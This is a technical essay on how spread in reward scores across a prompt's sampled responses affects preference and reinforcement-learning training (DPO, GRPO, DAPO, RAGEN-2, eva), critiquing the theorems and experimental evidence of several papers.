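The theorem mainly assumes that the curvature of $V$ is bounded, which is standard, and that $\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge c\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$ holds for every prompt with the same positive constant $c$.

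That second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. A small step along the gradient raises the expected reward by about $\eta\|\nabla V\|^2$, which the assumption makes a gain of about $\eta c\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. The rest of the proof shows that curvature and sampling noise don't cancel all of this gain.

The assumption doesn't follow from the policy's Fisher information matrix being positive definite, although Leng and colleagues say it does under mild conditions. Positive definiteness roughly means that every small change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. A counterexample is a policy with three possible responses, numbered −1, 0 and 1, and a single parameter $\theta$, where response $y$ has probability proportional to $e^{\theta y}$. At $\theta = 0$, all three responses are equally likely and the Fisher information is 2/3, which is positive. If response 0 gets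 a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the reward variance is 2/9, but the gradient is zero because $\theta = 0$ already maximizes the probability of response 0.

Language models are far more flexible than this. They also have far more possible responses than parameters, so a prompt's rewards could vary in ways that barely affect the gradient. The assumption may still be reasonable as a tendency. Leng and colleagues recorded larger gradients when they favored prompts with a high score for outcome variance and diversity of reasoning than when they drew prompts at random.

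### The theorems for DPO

DPO has no advantages to cancel, so it needs its own argument. For one preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,(1-p)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

where $p$ is the probability, according to the policy's implicit rewards, that the chosen response is the better one. The factor $1-p$ is large when the policy disagrees with the label and small when it already agrees.

Guo and colleagues bound the average of this gradient over a prompt's pairs:

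$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\| \;\le\; 8\,\beta\,T\,\gamma\cdot \mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$$

This is the paper's Theorem 4.1, where PVar is the online version, computed from the current policy's implicit rewards. The proof splits the pairs by whether $p$ is within a threshold $c$ of ½. Those within it contribute at most $4\beta T\gamma\cdot c$. The rest have total probability at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, so they contribute at most $4\beta T\gamma\cdot\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. Lowering $c$ shrinks the first bound but raises the second, and their sum is smallest at $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, where the constant is 7.56, which the paper rounds up to 8.

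The cube root makes this a weak bound. The scores (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) have a PVar of about 0.002, roughly 120 times below the maximum of 0.25, but the bound is only five times lower than it is at that maximum. The proof's estimates already limit the DPO gradient to $4\beta T\gamma$ on every prompt, and the theorem improves on that limit only when PVar is below 0.125.

### The gap in the proof

A more serious problem arises at the start of training, when every $p$ is ½ and every prompt's online PVar is therefore zero. According to the theorem, every prompt's gradient must then also be zero, so DPO could never make its first update.

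A prompt whose responses score alike can still teach the model something. With $p = ½$, the gradient for a pair is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_w - g_l)$, which is zero only if the two responses' gradients, $g_w$ and $g_l$, are equal.

The contradiction arises because the proof averages over $y_w$ and $y_l$ as if they were two independent draws from the policy, which makes "chosen" and "rejected" arbitrary names for two random responses. The average of $g_w - g_l$ is then zero by symmetry, and the bound on the pairs near ½ depends on this. If the labels carry any information, chosen responses differ systematically from rejected ones. That leaves a term of size $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\mathbb{E}[g_w] - \mathbb{E}[g_l]\|$, which doesn't shrink as online PVar goes to zero.

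Theorem 4.1 therefore describes DPO on preference labels assigned by coin flip, which nobody uses to train models. The best policy for such labels has no preference between responses, so a policy that already has almost none has little left to learn from them.

A further result, Theorem 4.2, is supposed to connect online PVar to the offline PVar that developers can compute, which uses a fixed reward model and responses from the initial policy. It replaces PVar in the bound with offline PVar plus three error terms:

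- twice the largest difference, over all possible responses, between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score
- a multiple of the largest error in the reward model's scores, compared with a true reward
- six times the total variation distance between the current policy's distribution over pairs of responses and the initial policy's, a measure of how far training has moved the policy

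Neither version of PVar involves the true reward, so the proof could compare them directly and leave out the reward model's error.

The main problem is the difference between the reward model's scores and the implicit rewards. Suppose the scores for a prompt span ten points, as they must for some of the prompts in these experiments. At the start of training the implicit rewards are all zero, so even after shifting the scores by the most favorable constant, at least one response is off by 5 or more. The error term is then at least 10, but the bound is informative only if offline PVar and all the errors add up to less than 0.125. Guo and colleagues argue that their strong empirical results suggest the errors are under control in practice. Good benchmark scores can't show that, and for a prompt like this one the errors are far too large at the first step.

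Since Theorem 4.2 builds on Theorem 4.1, it also inherits the problem with the labels.

### A better argument for DPO

A sounder argument starts from the labels. Suppose an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $q$, while the policy's implicit rewards put that probability at $p$. The label will be "$y_1$ is better" a fraction $q$ of the time and the reverse otherwise. Averaging the DPO gradient over the two cases gives

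$$-\beta\,(q - p)\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

At the first step $p$ is ½, so the average push is proportional to $q - ½$. Averaging over random pairs of the policy's responses gives a bound of $4\beta T\gamma\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}}$, where PVar is here the variance of the *annotator's* preference probabilities. Offline PVar estimates this variance, provided the reward model's score differences match the annotator's preferences. So at the first step, the measure that Guo and colleagues use in practice has a better justification than the one they give.

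After the first step, the gradient depends on the difference between $q$ and $p$. Even a prompt with a wide spread of rewards teaches the policy little more once the policy ranks the responses as the annotator does. A PVar score computed before training can't reflect this change.

The argument also depends on pairs being random and labels sometimes being wrong. Neither is true when the best response is paired with the worst and a reward model's ranking is used as the label. The higher-scored response always wins, so $q$ is 1 however small its lead, and at the first step a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 has the same factor of β/2 as a pair whose rewards differ by 3. A low-PVar prompt then has a small gradient only if its two responses are worded so similarly that $g_w$ and $g_l$ are nearly equal. That is plausible for "Are you an AI assistant?", but PVar doesn't measure how similar the wording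 is.

Guo and colleagues used this pairing in their main comparisons. To test whether PVar tracks the gradient, they ranked the prompts by PVar and plotted the training loss of models trained on the top half, the bottom half and a random half. The loss fell fastest and furthest for the top half. This fits their theory, but the curves would look much the same if high-PVar pairs were just easier to separate. Each curve measures the loss on a different set of prompts, and it is easier for a model to separate a refusal from a working attack than two polite agreements.

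### Label noise

When people label the pairs, the formula with $q - p$ means that DPO's first step is as large on a near-tie as on a clear-cut pair, other things being equal. On a near-tie, though, that step goes in the wrong direction almost half the time.

| Lead of the better response | Labels that are right | Net push, as a share of a full step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 46% |
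| 3 | 95% | 91% |

If the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, a majority vote needs about 1,100 labels to pick the better of two responses 0.1 apart in reward with 95% reliability. When the responses are 3 apart, one label is enough. Labels for low-spread prompts are therefore nearly random, and in DPO these prompts produce full-sized steps that mostly undo one another. In policy-gradient training with a plain group baseline, the same prompts produce almost no update.

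*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of the margin by comparing learning from the original scores with learning from scores spaced evenly in the same order, which makes the smallest margin as wide as possible. With little data, the evenly spaced scores led to much more accurate rankings. The advantage shrank as the data grew, because even a small margin gives the right order with enough labels.

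For fitting a reward model, the argument can go the other way, because a label adds little when one response is already known to be much better. A label carries $q(1-q)$ of information about the size of the score difference, where $q$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a lead of 3, so by this measure a near-tie is more than five times as informative.

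A preference label on two responses that score alike is informative only if the responses differ. In a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response, the information is $q(1-q)$ multiplied by the square of the difference in features. Two near-identical ways of saying "yes, I'm an AI" have almost no difference in features, so a label on them provides almost no information. A short, precise answer and a long, thorough one may also score the same, but labels on such pairs can show how people weigh brevity against detail. The prompts that produce these two kinds of pairs both have a reward spread near zero, so a filter based on the scores alone would drop them both.

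## What happens when prompts whose responses all score alike are thrown out?

In reinforcement learning, discarding prompts whose responses all receive the same reward barely changes what the model learns, because those prompts contribute almost nothing to training. The benefit comes from replacing them in the batch with other prompts, which requires sampling more responses.

Exact ties are common when scores are coarse, such as pass/fail marks or ratings from 1 to 5. On a continuous scale, two responses rarely get the same score, so a developer who wants to drop near ties has to choose a threshold. Dropping near ties is a stronger intervention than dropping exact ties, because near ties do affect training.

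### Ties in preference data

DPO needs a chosen and a rejected response, so it can't use tied pairs. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and people rated the responses on five-point scales. To make DPO pairs, they took the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 training pairs. The training split has about 10,150 prompts, so roughly 29% had tied responses.

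This rule drops a pair of responses whether both are excellent or both are useless. DPO can't learn from such pairs, but the reward model in the same paper can still use their ratings because it learns to predict the rating of each response.

*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much milder rule, dropping a prompt only when all 16 of its responses score the same. A reward model that outputs real numbers will hardly ever give 16 different texts the same score, so the rule probably removes few prompts except those the policy answers in the same words every time. Removing near ties requires a minimum gap in scores, such as the 2-point threshold in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline.

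### How often pass/fail responses tie

Most research on discarding tied prompts concerns reinforcement learning on tasks like mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses all tie is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $n = 8$, the first term is 0.43 and the second is negligible. A filter would therefore drop this prompt 43% of the time, even though the policy gets it wrong 10% of the time.

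| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 0.1 gives the same figures as 0.9.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme case. A model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of a set of grade-school maths questions when its prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight responses are entirely wrong, so a run that samples 6,400 groups produces about 40 useful ones. Another prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, which makes 80% of groups useful.

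That 80% is a best case because it was calculated as if every question were equally hard. If the model always solved 18.3% of the questions and never solved the others, its average would be the same, but the responses within every group would score alike.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the tied prompts instead of just dropping them. It calls this dynamic sampling:

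1. Draw a batch of prompts, sample 16 responses to each, and mark every response right or wrong.
2. Drop each prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong.
3. Put the remaining prompts in a buffer. If the buffer isn't full, go back to step 1.
4. Update the policy on the full buffer.

Without the refill, fewer prompts contribute to each update as the policy learns to solve more of them on every attempt, and the gradient gets noisier. Adding dynamic sampling to four other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. That is a gain of only two or three problems, since the competition has 30. Training needed more samples per step but fewer steps.

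Refilling the batch doesn't change the average direction of training. Call one group's contribution to the update $g$, and let $\tau$ be the share of groups that tie. Tied groups have $g = 0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{1-\tau}$$

The average update gets larger but keeps the same direction, assuming there is no penalty for drifting from the reference policy (DAPO has none). Dynamic sampling is therefore much like training with a larger batch whose size adjusts automatically.

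*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. By the argument above, plain GRPO has the same bias, since a group whose responses all score alike contributes nothing there either.

If this is right, dynamic sampling should speed up learning per step but have little effect on final performance. *Prompt replay* (2026) reports a similar result for a related method, which reduces ties by reusing prompts of medium difficulty. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run at first, but the two runs eventually converged.

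Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, tested dynamic sampling on two Qwen3 models. The table averages their accuracy figures over six maths benchmarks. It includes their own method, RL-ZVP, which trains on tied prompts instead of dropping them.

| Method | 1.7B model: accuracy | Responses sampled | 8B model: accuracy | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 31.1 | 172,000 | 49.9 | 541,000 |
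| Dynamic sampling, same number of updates | 32.9 | 422,000 | 49.6 | 2,859,000 |
| Dynamic sampling, limited responses | 30.6 | 172,000 | 35.1 | 827,000 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9 | 172,000 | 55.1 | 541,000 |

On the larger model, dynamic sampling used more than five times as many responses as plain GRPO but performed no better. When the number of responses was limited, it performed far worse. The untrained model solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch took about 50 times the usual sampling, and the run made only 32 updates, compared with 1,056 for plain GRPO.

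*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not accuracy. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the bad ones. DAPO's filter can't do this because it drops whole prompts, so either the explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different filter.

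### Filtering near ties

A filter changes the direction of training when the prompts it drops would have affected the model's updates. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that learn tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The training objective includes a penalty for drifting from the reference policy and a bonus for randomness. Each term's influence is about the same on every prompt, so the two terms dominate on prompts with low reward variance, where the reward's influence is weak.

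The team blames this for what it calls template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on the task. An experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the first half of this account. When a model was trained on 190 maths problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, the drift penalty dominated the updates.

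The RAGEN-2 filter runs at every training step:

1. Sample several attempts at each prompt and compute the variance of their rewards.
2. Rank the prompts from highest variance to lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding up the variances, until the sum reaches a set share of the batch's total (90% in the main experiments).
4. Update the policy only on the prompts counted so far.

The four prompts in the earlier worked example had variances of 9 (C), 5.33 (D), 1.67 (B) and 0 (A), which add up to 16. Ninety percent of that is 14.4. C and D together reach only 14.33, so the filter also keeps B and drops only A. With the share set at 80%, it would keep C and D, and at 50% only C, the prompt with a single very low-scoring response.

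Because the threshold is relative, the number of prompts kept varies by batch. Wang and colleagues say the filter can reject an entire batch when most of its prompts carry a weak signal, but their formula doesn't allow this. If every prompt has the same tiny variance, the filter keeps about 90% of them.

With a 3-billion-parameter model and PPO, the filter raised the peak success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation task on slippery ground. It made almost no difference on two maths tasks where the model already scored above 90%. The average gain over the four tasks was 6.9 points with PPO, 2.9 with DAPO, which already drops prompts whose responses all score exactly the same, and about 2.4 with GRPO. The published figure for GRPO is 3.7, but that doesn't match the paper's results for the four tasks.

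Small differences between these results probably mean little, because the paper reports both 12.9% and 15.6% for unfiltered training on Sokoban with the same model and the same number of prompts and attempts.

Another experiment on Sokoban gives stronger evidence that variance matters. The team ranked the prompts in each batch by variance, split them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each quarter. The success rates, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Training on either of the top two quarters alone beat training on everything.

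The filter can also hurt. With GRPO on FrozenLake, it lowered success by 5 points in one setting, where reward variance was similar for all prompts and the filter discarded useful data. The standard deviation of the prompts' variances divided by their mean was 0.33 there, compared with more than 1.1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped. A developer can compute this ratio from one batch before training, though three settings are few to base a rule on. The filter's advantage also disappeared when FrozenLake's ground was so slippery that most of the variance in reward came from luck.

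### Filtering once, before training

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) filter the prompts only once, using responses from the initial model. Their tasks include revising paragraphs of scientific papers (the ParaRev dataset) and answering medical questions (RaR-Medicine). No program can check these answers, so the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning.

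Most words in a long reference answer are about equally probable whatever the model's reasoning was. A variance averaged over the whole answer can therefore be small even if a few important words depend heavily on the reasoning. Their filter instead looks at the 10% of tokens whose probability varies most between responses. They compared it with plain averaging and with no filter, measuring how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

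| Filter | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Variance averaged over all tokens | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Variance of the most variable tokens | 59.8% | 55.7% |

The token-based filter shows these gains of 2.0 and 1.5 points while keeping only 18% of the ParaRev prompts and 16% of the medical ones. But the comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size. Xu and colleagues report that training on the full datasets makes the model collapse, so part of the gain may come from using less data, regardless of which prompts are kept. The two filters differ by 1.2 points on one dataset and 0.5 on the other.

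Their reason for filtering is that GRPO inflates near ties. Dropping those prompts removes misleading updates, while dropping exact ties removes empty ones.

In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn images of Japanese documents into structured data. They kept a prompt only if the standard deviation of its rewards was above a minimum and their mean was neither too high nor too low, which left about 7,000 of 25,000 prompts. They report no run without the filter, so its effect is unknown.

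They suggest setting the floor at a percentile of the observed standard deviations. When they stopped the reward from penalizing page elements for being listed in a different order, the standard deviations fell, and the old floor would have been too strict.

### What the filtering costs

A filter can detect a tie only after the model has generated the responses. If a share $\tau$ of the prompts tie, filling a batch takes $1/(1-\tau)$ times as many responses, which is twice as many when half the prompts tie and ten times as many when 90% do. Le and colleagues found that sampling took up about half the time of an ordinary training step. At that rate, refilling a batch in which half the prompts tie would make the step about one and a half times as long.

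The RAGEN-2 filter needs no extra sampling because it doesn't refill the batch. It samples the same number of attempts and updates the model on fewer of them, which cut the time per step by 26–41% on Sokoban.

The share of ties also changes during training. In the runs by Le and colleagues, it ranged from about 30% to 99% of a batch. Ties are most common at the start, when the policy often fails every attempt, and near the end, when it often succeeds every time. A filter that runs once before training can't adjust to these changes. It may drop a problem that the policy would have begun to solve a few hundred steps later, and it keeps problems long after the policy has mastered them.

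Predicting which prompts will get responses that all score alike can save samples. *Act Only When It Pays* found that prompts that are uninformative in one pass through the data tend to stay uninformative in the next few, so its method, GRESO, skips many of them before sampling. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, GRESO needed 4.0 times as many responses as plain GRPO on the 8B model, while dynamic sampling needed 5.3 times as many. GRESO's average accuracy was slightly lower, at 49.0.

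Another way is to stop sampling early. BEACON estimates the distribution of a prompt's rewards after three responses and samples another only if the expected improvement in the best score justifies the extra computation. When the scores hardly vary, it stops. Wan and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval. It sampled 7.8 responses per prompt on average instead of 32, and the win rate fell from 36.0% to 33.5%.

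Early stopping is risky if the aim is to find rare failures, which small samples often miss.

### Learning from tied prompts

GRPO rewards a correct response only if another response in the group is wrong. Le and colleagues argue that a correct response deserves a reward anyway, and a wrong one a penalty. For tied groups, RL-ZVP replaces the zero advantage with one that varies from token to token:

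$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all responses are right} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if all are wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities at position $t$, which measures how uncertain the policy was there. $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the response, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The tokens where the policy was least certain get the largest reward in correct responses. They get the smallest penalty in wrong ones, so that the policy can still try other lines of reasoning from the same point.

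Averaged over the six benchmarks, RL-ZVP beat plain GRPO by 2.8 points on the small model and 5.2 on the large one, with the same number of responses. Its largest gain on a single benchmark was 8.6 points.

It is less clear why it works. $H_t$ depends only on the text before position $t$, so it is the same whichever token comes next, and the gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over the possible next tokens. On a prompt that the policy *always* solves, the pushes should therefore roughly cancel over many samples. (The method also divides by the length of the response, so they don't cancel exactly.)

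This suggests that, among the all-right groups, the useful signal comes mainly from prompts that the policy sometimes fails but happened to get right in every sample. If the policy succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time and gets eight right answers in a row, making those answers more likely reduces its chance of failing.

Other tests of RL-ZVP are less favorable. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that methods of this kind, which get no help from a stronger model, performed about the same as plain GRPO. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that high entropy shows only that the policy was uncertain, so RL-ZVP may reinforce confused steps as well as good ones. In that paper's experiments, models trained only on tied groups scored 3.2 points higher on average with its own method than with RL-ZVP.

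All-wrong prompts need a different remedy from all-right ones, because the policy's own samples contain no correct answer to imitate. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions, but only for these prompts. Lee and colleagues instead add two answers to the prompt, a correct one from a stronger model and a wrong one from the policy, and let the policy try again without telling it which is correct.

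On 16 benchmarks with images, this method raised the average score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model to 50.3, compared with 45.5 for a version of GRPO that also revisited hard questions. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the scores were 62.0 and 59.2. The method applies to every question the model gets wrong more than half the time, so prompts whose sampled responses are all wrong account for only part of the gain.

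If the policy occasionally solves a prompt, sampling more responses may be enough to find a success. *Reinforce-Ada* adapts the number of samples to the prompt, which helps the policy learn from problems it rarely solves. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt based on that prompt's history. But extra sampling can take a lot of compute. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of at least one success.

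The same distinction matters for preference data. If a chatbot always explains how to hack a computer and the explanations all score equally badly, a filter based on spread drops that prompt along with "Are you an AI assistant?". The developer can tell the two apart by their mean scores. The developer can safely skip a prompt with a high mean, but one with a low mean needs a better response from a person or another model, which DPO could then use as the preferred response.

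## Which experiments find that widely spread prompts train better models?

Two groups report that preference training works better on prompts whose responses have widely spread rewards. Guo and colleagues ranked prompts by PVar, and Ye and colleagues sampled them by reward gap. Most of their gains over random or uniform choice are between one and three points, and neither group reports repeated training runs. Two other 2025 studies found the opposite.

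### Top, random and bottom halves

Guo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with prompts from UltraFeedback and from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. They ranked the prompts by PVar, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They then used DPO to train a separate model on each of the top half, the bottom half and a random half, pairing the best response to each prompt with the worst and going through the data twice.

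Each cell below gives the win rates after training on the top, random and bottom half, in that order.

| Model | Prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 40.9 / 39.3 / 38.6 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
| Llama | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 39.3 / 37.5 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral | UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 36.1 / 36.1 / 35.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
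| Mistral | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 34.5 / 31.6 / 30.7 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

The top half by PVar beat the random half in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Its average lead was 1.9 points on the length-controlled win rate, 1.2 on the raw win rate and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. Llama's length-controlled win rate was 24.8% before this training. Training on a random half of UltraFeedback raised it by ten points, and choosing the half by PVar raised it by another 1.3.

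No single row is convincing, since Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at one to two points. The consistency across settings is better evidence. When they repeated the experiment with DPO's $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the top half again had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four settings. If PVar made no difference and the eight comparisons across both values of $\beta$ were independent, the top half would beat the random half in all eight with probability 1/256. The actual probability is somewhat higher because the settings share benchmark questions.

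The second experiment's Arena-Hard scores for Mistral on Chatbot Arena prompts are 20.4, 18.0 and 16.7, identical to those in the first. Three models trained with a different $\beta$ are unlikely to have matched to the decimal, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

The random half also did worse than expected. About half of its prompts come from the top half and half from the bottom, so it should score near the middle. If low-PVar prompts neither helped nor hurt, it should score closer to the top, because it would contain half of the useful prompts and the first few thousand useful prompts usually help most. But averaged over the eight settings, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.2 points from the bottom half to the random half, and by 1.7 from the random half to the top. The other two measures show the same pattern. An unlucky draw of prompts probably isn't the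 cause, since a random half of a dataset this large closely resembles the whole. Guo and colleagues don't comment on this result.

The experiment also didn't include a model trained on all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether a developer who has already scored everything should discard the bottom half. Because the best response is paired with the worst, the top half has both more varied prompts and wider gaps within its training pairs.

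As a qualitative check, Guo and colleagues asked the trained models why turkeys became the official food of Thanksgiving. The model trained on low-PVar prompts accepted the premise, while the one trained on high-PVar prompts answered that turkeys aren't the official food. They suggest that high-PVar prompts often reflect human disagreement about complex criteria, but PVar can't show that because it measures spread under a single reward model.

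### PVar against the reward gap

A second experiment compares selecting half the prompts by PVar with selecting half by reward gap. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on prompts from HH-RLHF and from WebGPT, a set of about 20,000 factual question-and-answer items. They measured the spread with Skywork reward models of three sizes. The table shows how many more points models scored on AlpacaEval when trained on the high-PVar half instead of the wide-gap half.

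| Reward model | HH-RLHF, raw | HH-RLHF, length-controlled | WebGPT, raw | WebGPT, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

PVar wins all twelve comparisons. Its average lead is 1.1 points with the 8B reward model, 1.9 with the 3B model and 1.1 with the 1B model. The lead is never largest with the 1B model, and on HH-RLHF the raw lead falls by half. These results contradict Guo and colleagues' claim that the lead widens significantly with the 1B model, which they take as evidence that PVar copes better with noisy rewards.

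Another reason for doubt is that on HH-RLHF, the half of the prompts with the *lowest* PVar beat the wide-gap half on the length-controlled win rate, with both the 8B reward model (35.0 against 34.7) and the 3B one (34.9 against 33.7). The two halves should share few prompts, because a prompt with a wide gap seldom has a low PVar. Differences of about a point in this experiment therefore seem much more likely to be noise than evidence that a wide gap is a bad reason to choose a prompt and a high PVar is a good one, since the two usually go together.

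Guo and colleagues don't report how many prompts the high-PVar half and the wide-gap half share. If the two halves share most of their prompts, which is plausible with five responses per prompt, the few that differ would have to account for the entire two-point lead. This experiment also has no random half.

### The top tenth against the whole dataset

Guo and colleagues report that the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar train a better model than the full dataset. For this test, they used UltraFeedback's original response pairs and labels instead of making new ones.

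| Llama trained on | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 24.8 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Top 10% by PVar | 34.3 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| All prompts, best checkpoint | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| All prompts, final model | 32.5 | 36.4 | 28.8 |

The half-point gap between 37.0 and 36.5 is well within chance, although the paper calls 37.0 "significantly higher". The length-controlled lead is larger, at 1.8 points, but still no larger than the standard error the paper gives for a single score.

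A bigger problem is that no model was trained on a *random* 10%. The full run had stopped improving by about two thirds of the way through, which means much of the dataset was redundant for this model. A random tenth might have done nearly as well as the chosen one, or even beaten the full dataset if the later steps of a long DPO run do some harm. The experiment supports the claim that 6,000 prompts can be enough, but it doesn't show that selecting them by PVar helped.

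GPT-4 produced the annotations, so the experiment doesn't show a saving in human labels either. Guo and colleagues computed PVar from Llama's own responses, but the responses in UltraFeedback's pairs come from other models, so a prompt on which Llama's answers vary widely may still have a labelled pair whose responses are nearly equal in quality.

The two UltraFeedback experiments can be compared because both trained the same Llama model. When Llama generated fresh responses and the reward model ranked them, training on even the bottom half of prompts by PVar gave scores of 34.8, 38.6 and 30.7. These scores beat the top 10% with the original pairs on all three measures, and the full dataset by about two points on each. The source of the responses and labels seems to have mattered more than the choice of prompts.

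### Rewriting the prompts with the widest gaps

Ye and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used spread to decide which prompts to rewrite. Their system is called eva.

In the eva experiment, a first round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with six responses each, raised Gemma-2-9B-it's Arena-Hard score from 41.3 to 51.6. For the second round, eva sampled a quarter of those prompts, with probability proportional to the gap in reward between each prompt's responses. It rewrote each sampled prompt several times, for instance by adding a constraint or moving the question to a new topic. The model from the first round then trained on fresh responses to a new set of the same size, with 80% rewritten prompts and 20% originals.

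To compare measures, Ye and colleagues changed only the weights used in the draw.

| Weight used to draw prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| Reward gap | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| Best minus average | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0 | 55.96 |
| Average reward | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Equal weights | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Inverse of average reward | 56.7 | 55.04 |
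| Reward variance | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Inverse of reward gap | 52.3 | 53.84 |

The strongest result here is the 7.8-point difference on Arena-Hard between weighting prompts by the gap and weighting them by its inverse. Each score has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so the choice of benchmark questions is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The gap's 2.6-point lead over equal weights, however, could easily be luck.

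The measures rank differently on AlpacaEval, where variance beats equal weights by 1.2 points and the inverse gap beats them by 0.4. The default version of eva gained only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval from the entire second round.

Topic may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues found that over several rounds eva shifts its training prompts toward maths and coding, and Arena-Hard has many more technical questions than AlpacaEval. Adding more coding prompts without measuring spread might produce a similar gain on Arena-Hard, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

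Length may also matter, since judges tend to favor long answers and the average answer grew from 651 to 733 in eva's second round. Correcting for length and formatting can change results considerably. *AERO* (2026), which tests a way of deciding when preference training needs an expensive judge, applied Arena-Hard's control for both to its 8-billion-parameter models. Their confidence intervals then overlapped substantially, and the starting model ranked above two of the trained ones.

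### Why would variance lose to equal weights?

It is odd that variance did worse than equal weights on Arena-Hard while the gap did better, because the two measures are closely related. Ye and colleagues explain that prompts with identical variance can have very different ranges of reward. With six responses, there is a limit to how different. For a given gap $R$, the variance is smallest when the four middle responses lie exactly halfway between the extremes, and largest when three responses lie at each end:

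$$0.1\,R^2 \;\le\; s^2 \;\le\; 0.3\,R^2$$

The gaps of two prompts with the same variance can therefore differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7. A prompt with twice the gap of another always has higher variance.

A better explanation is that eva uses the measure as a sampling weight, and variance grows with the square of the gap. If one prompt's scores are spread three times as widely as another's, weighting by the gap makes it three times as likely to be drawn, while weighting by variance makes it nine times as likely. Variance therefore favors extreme prompts, including those like prompt C in the worked example, which has three good responses and one very bad one. Since eva makes several new prompts from each one it draws, favoring a few prompts this heavily could make the next training set less varied than equal weights would.

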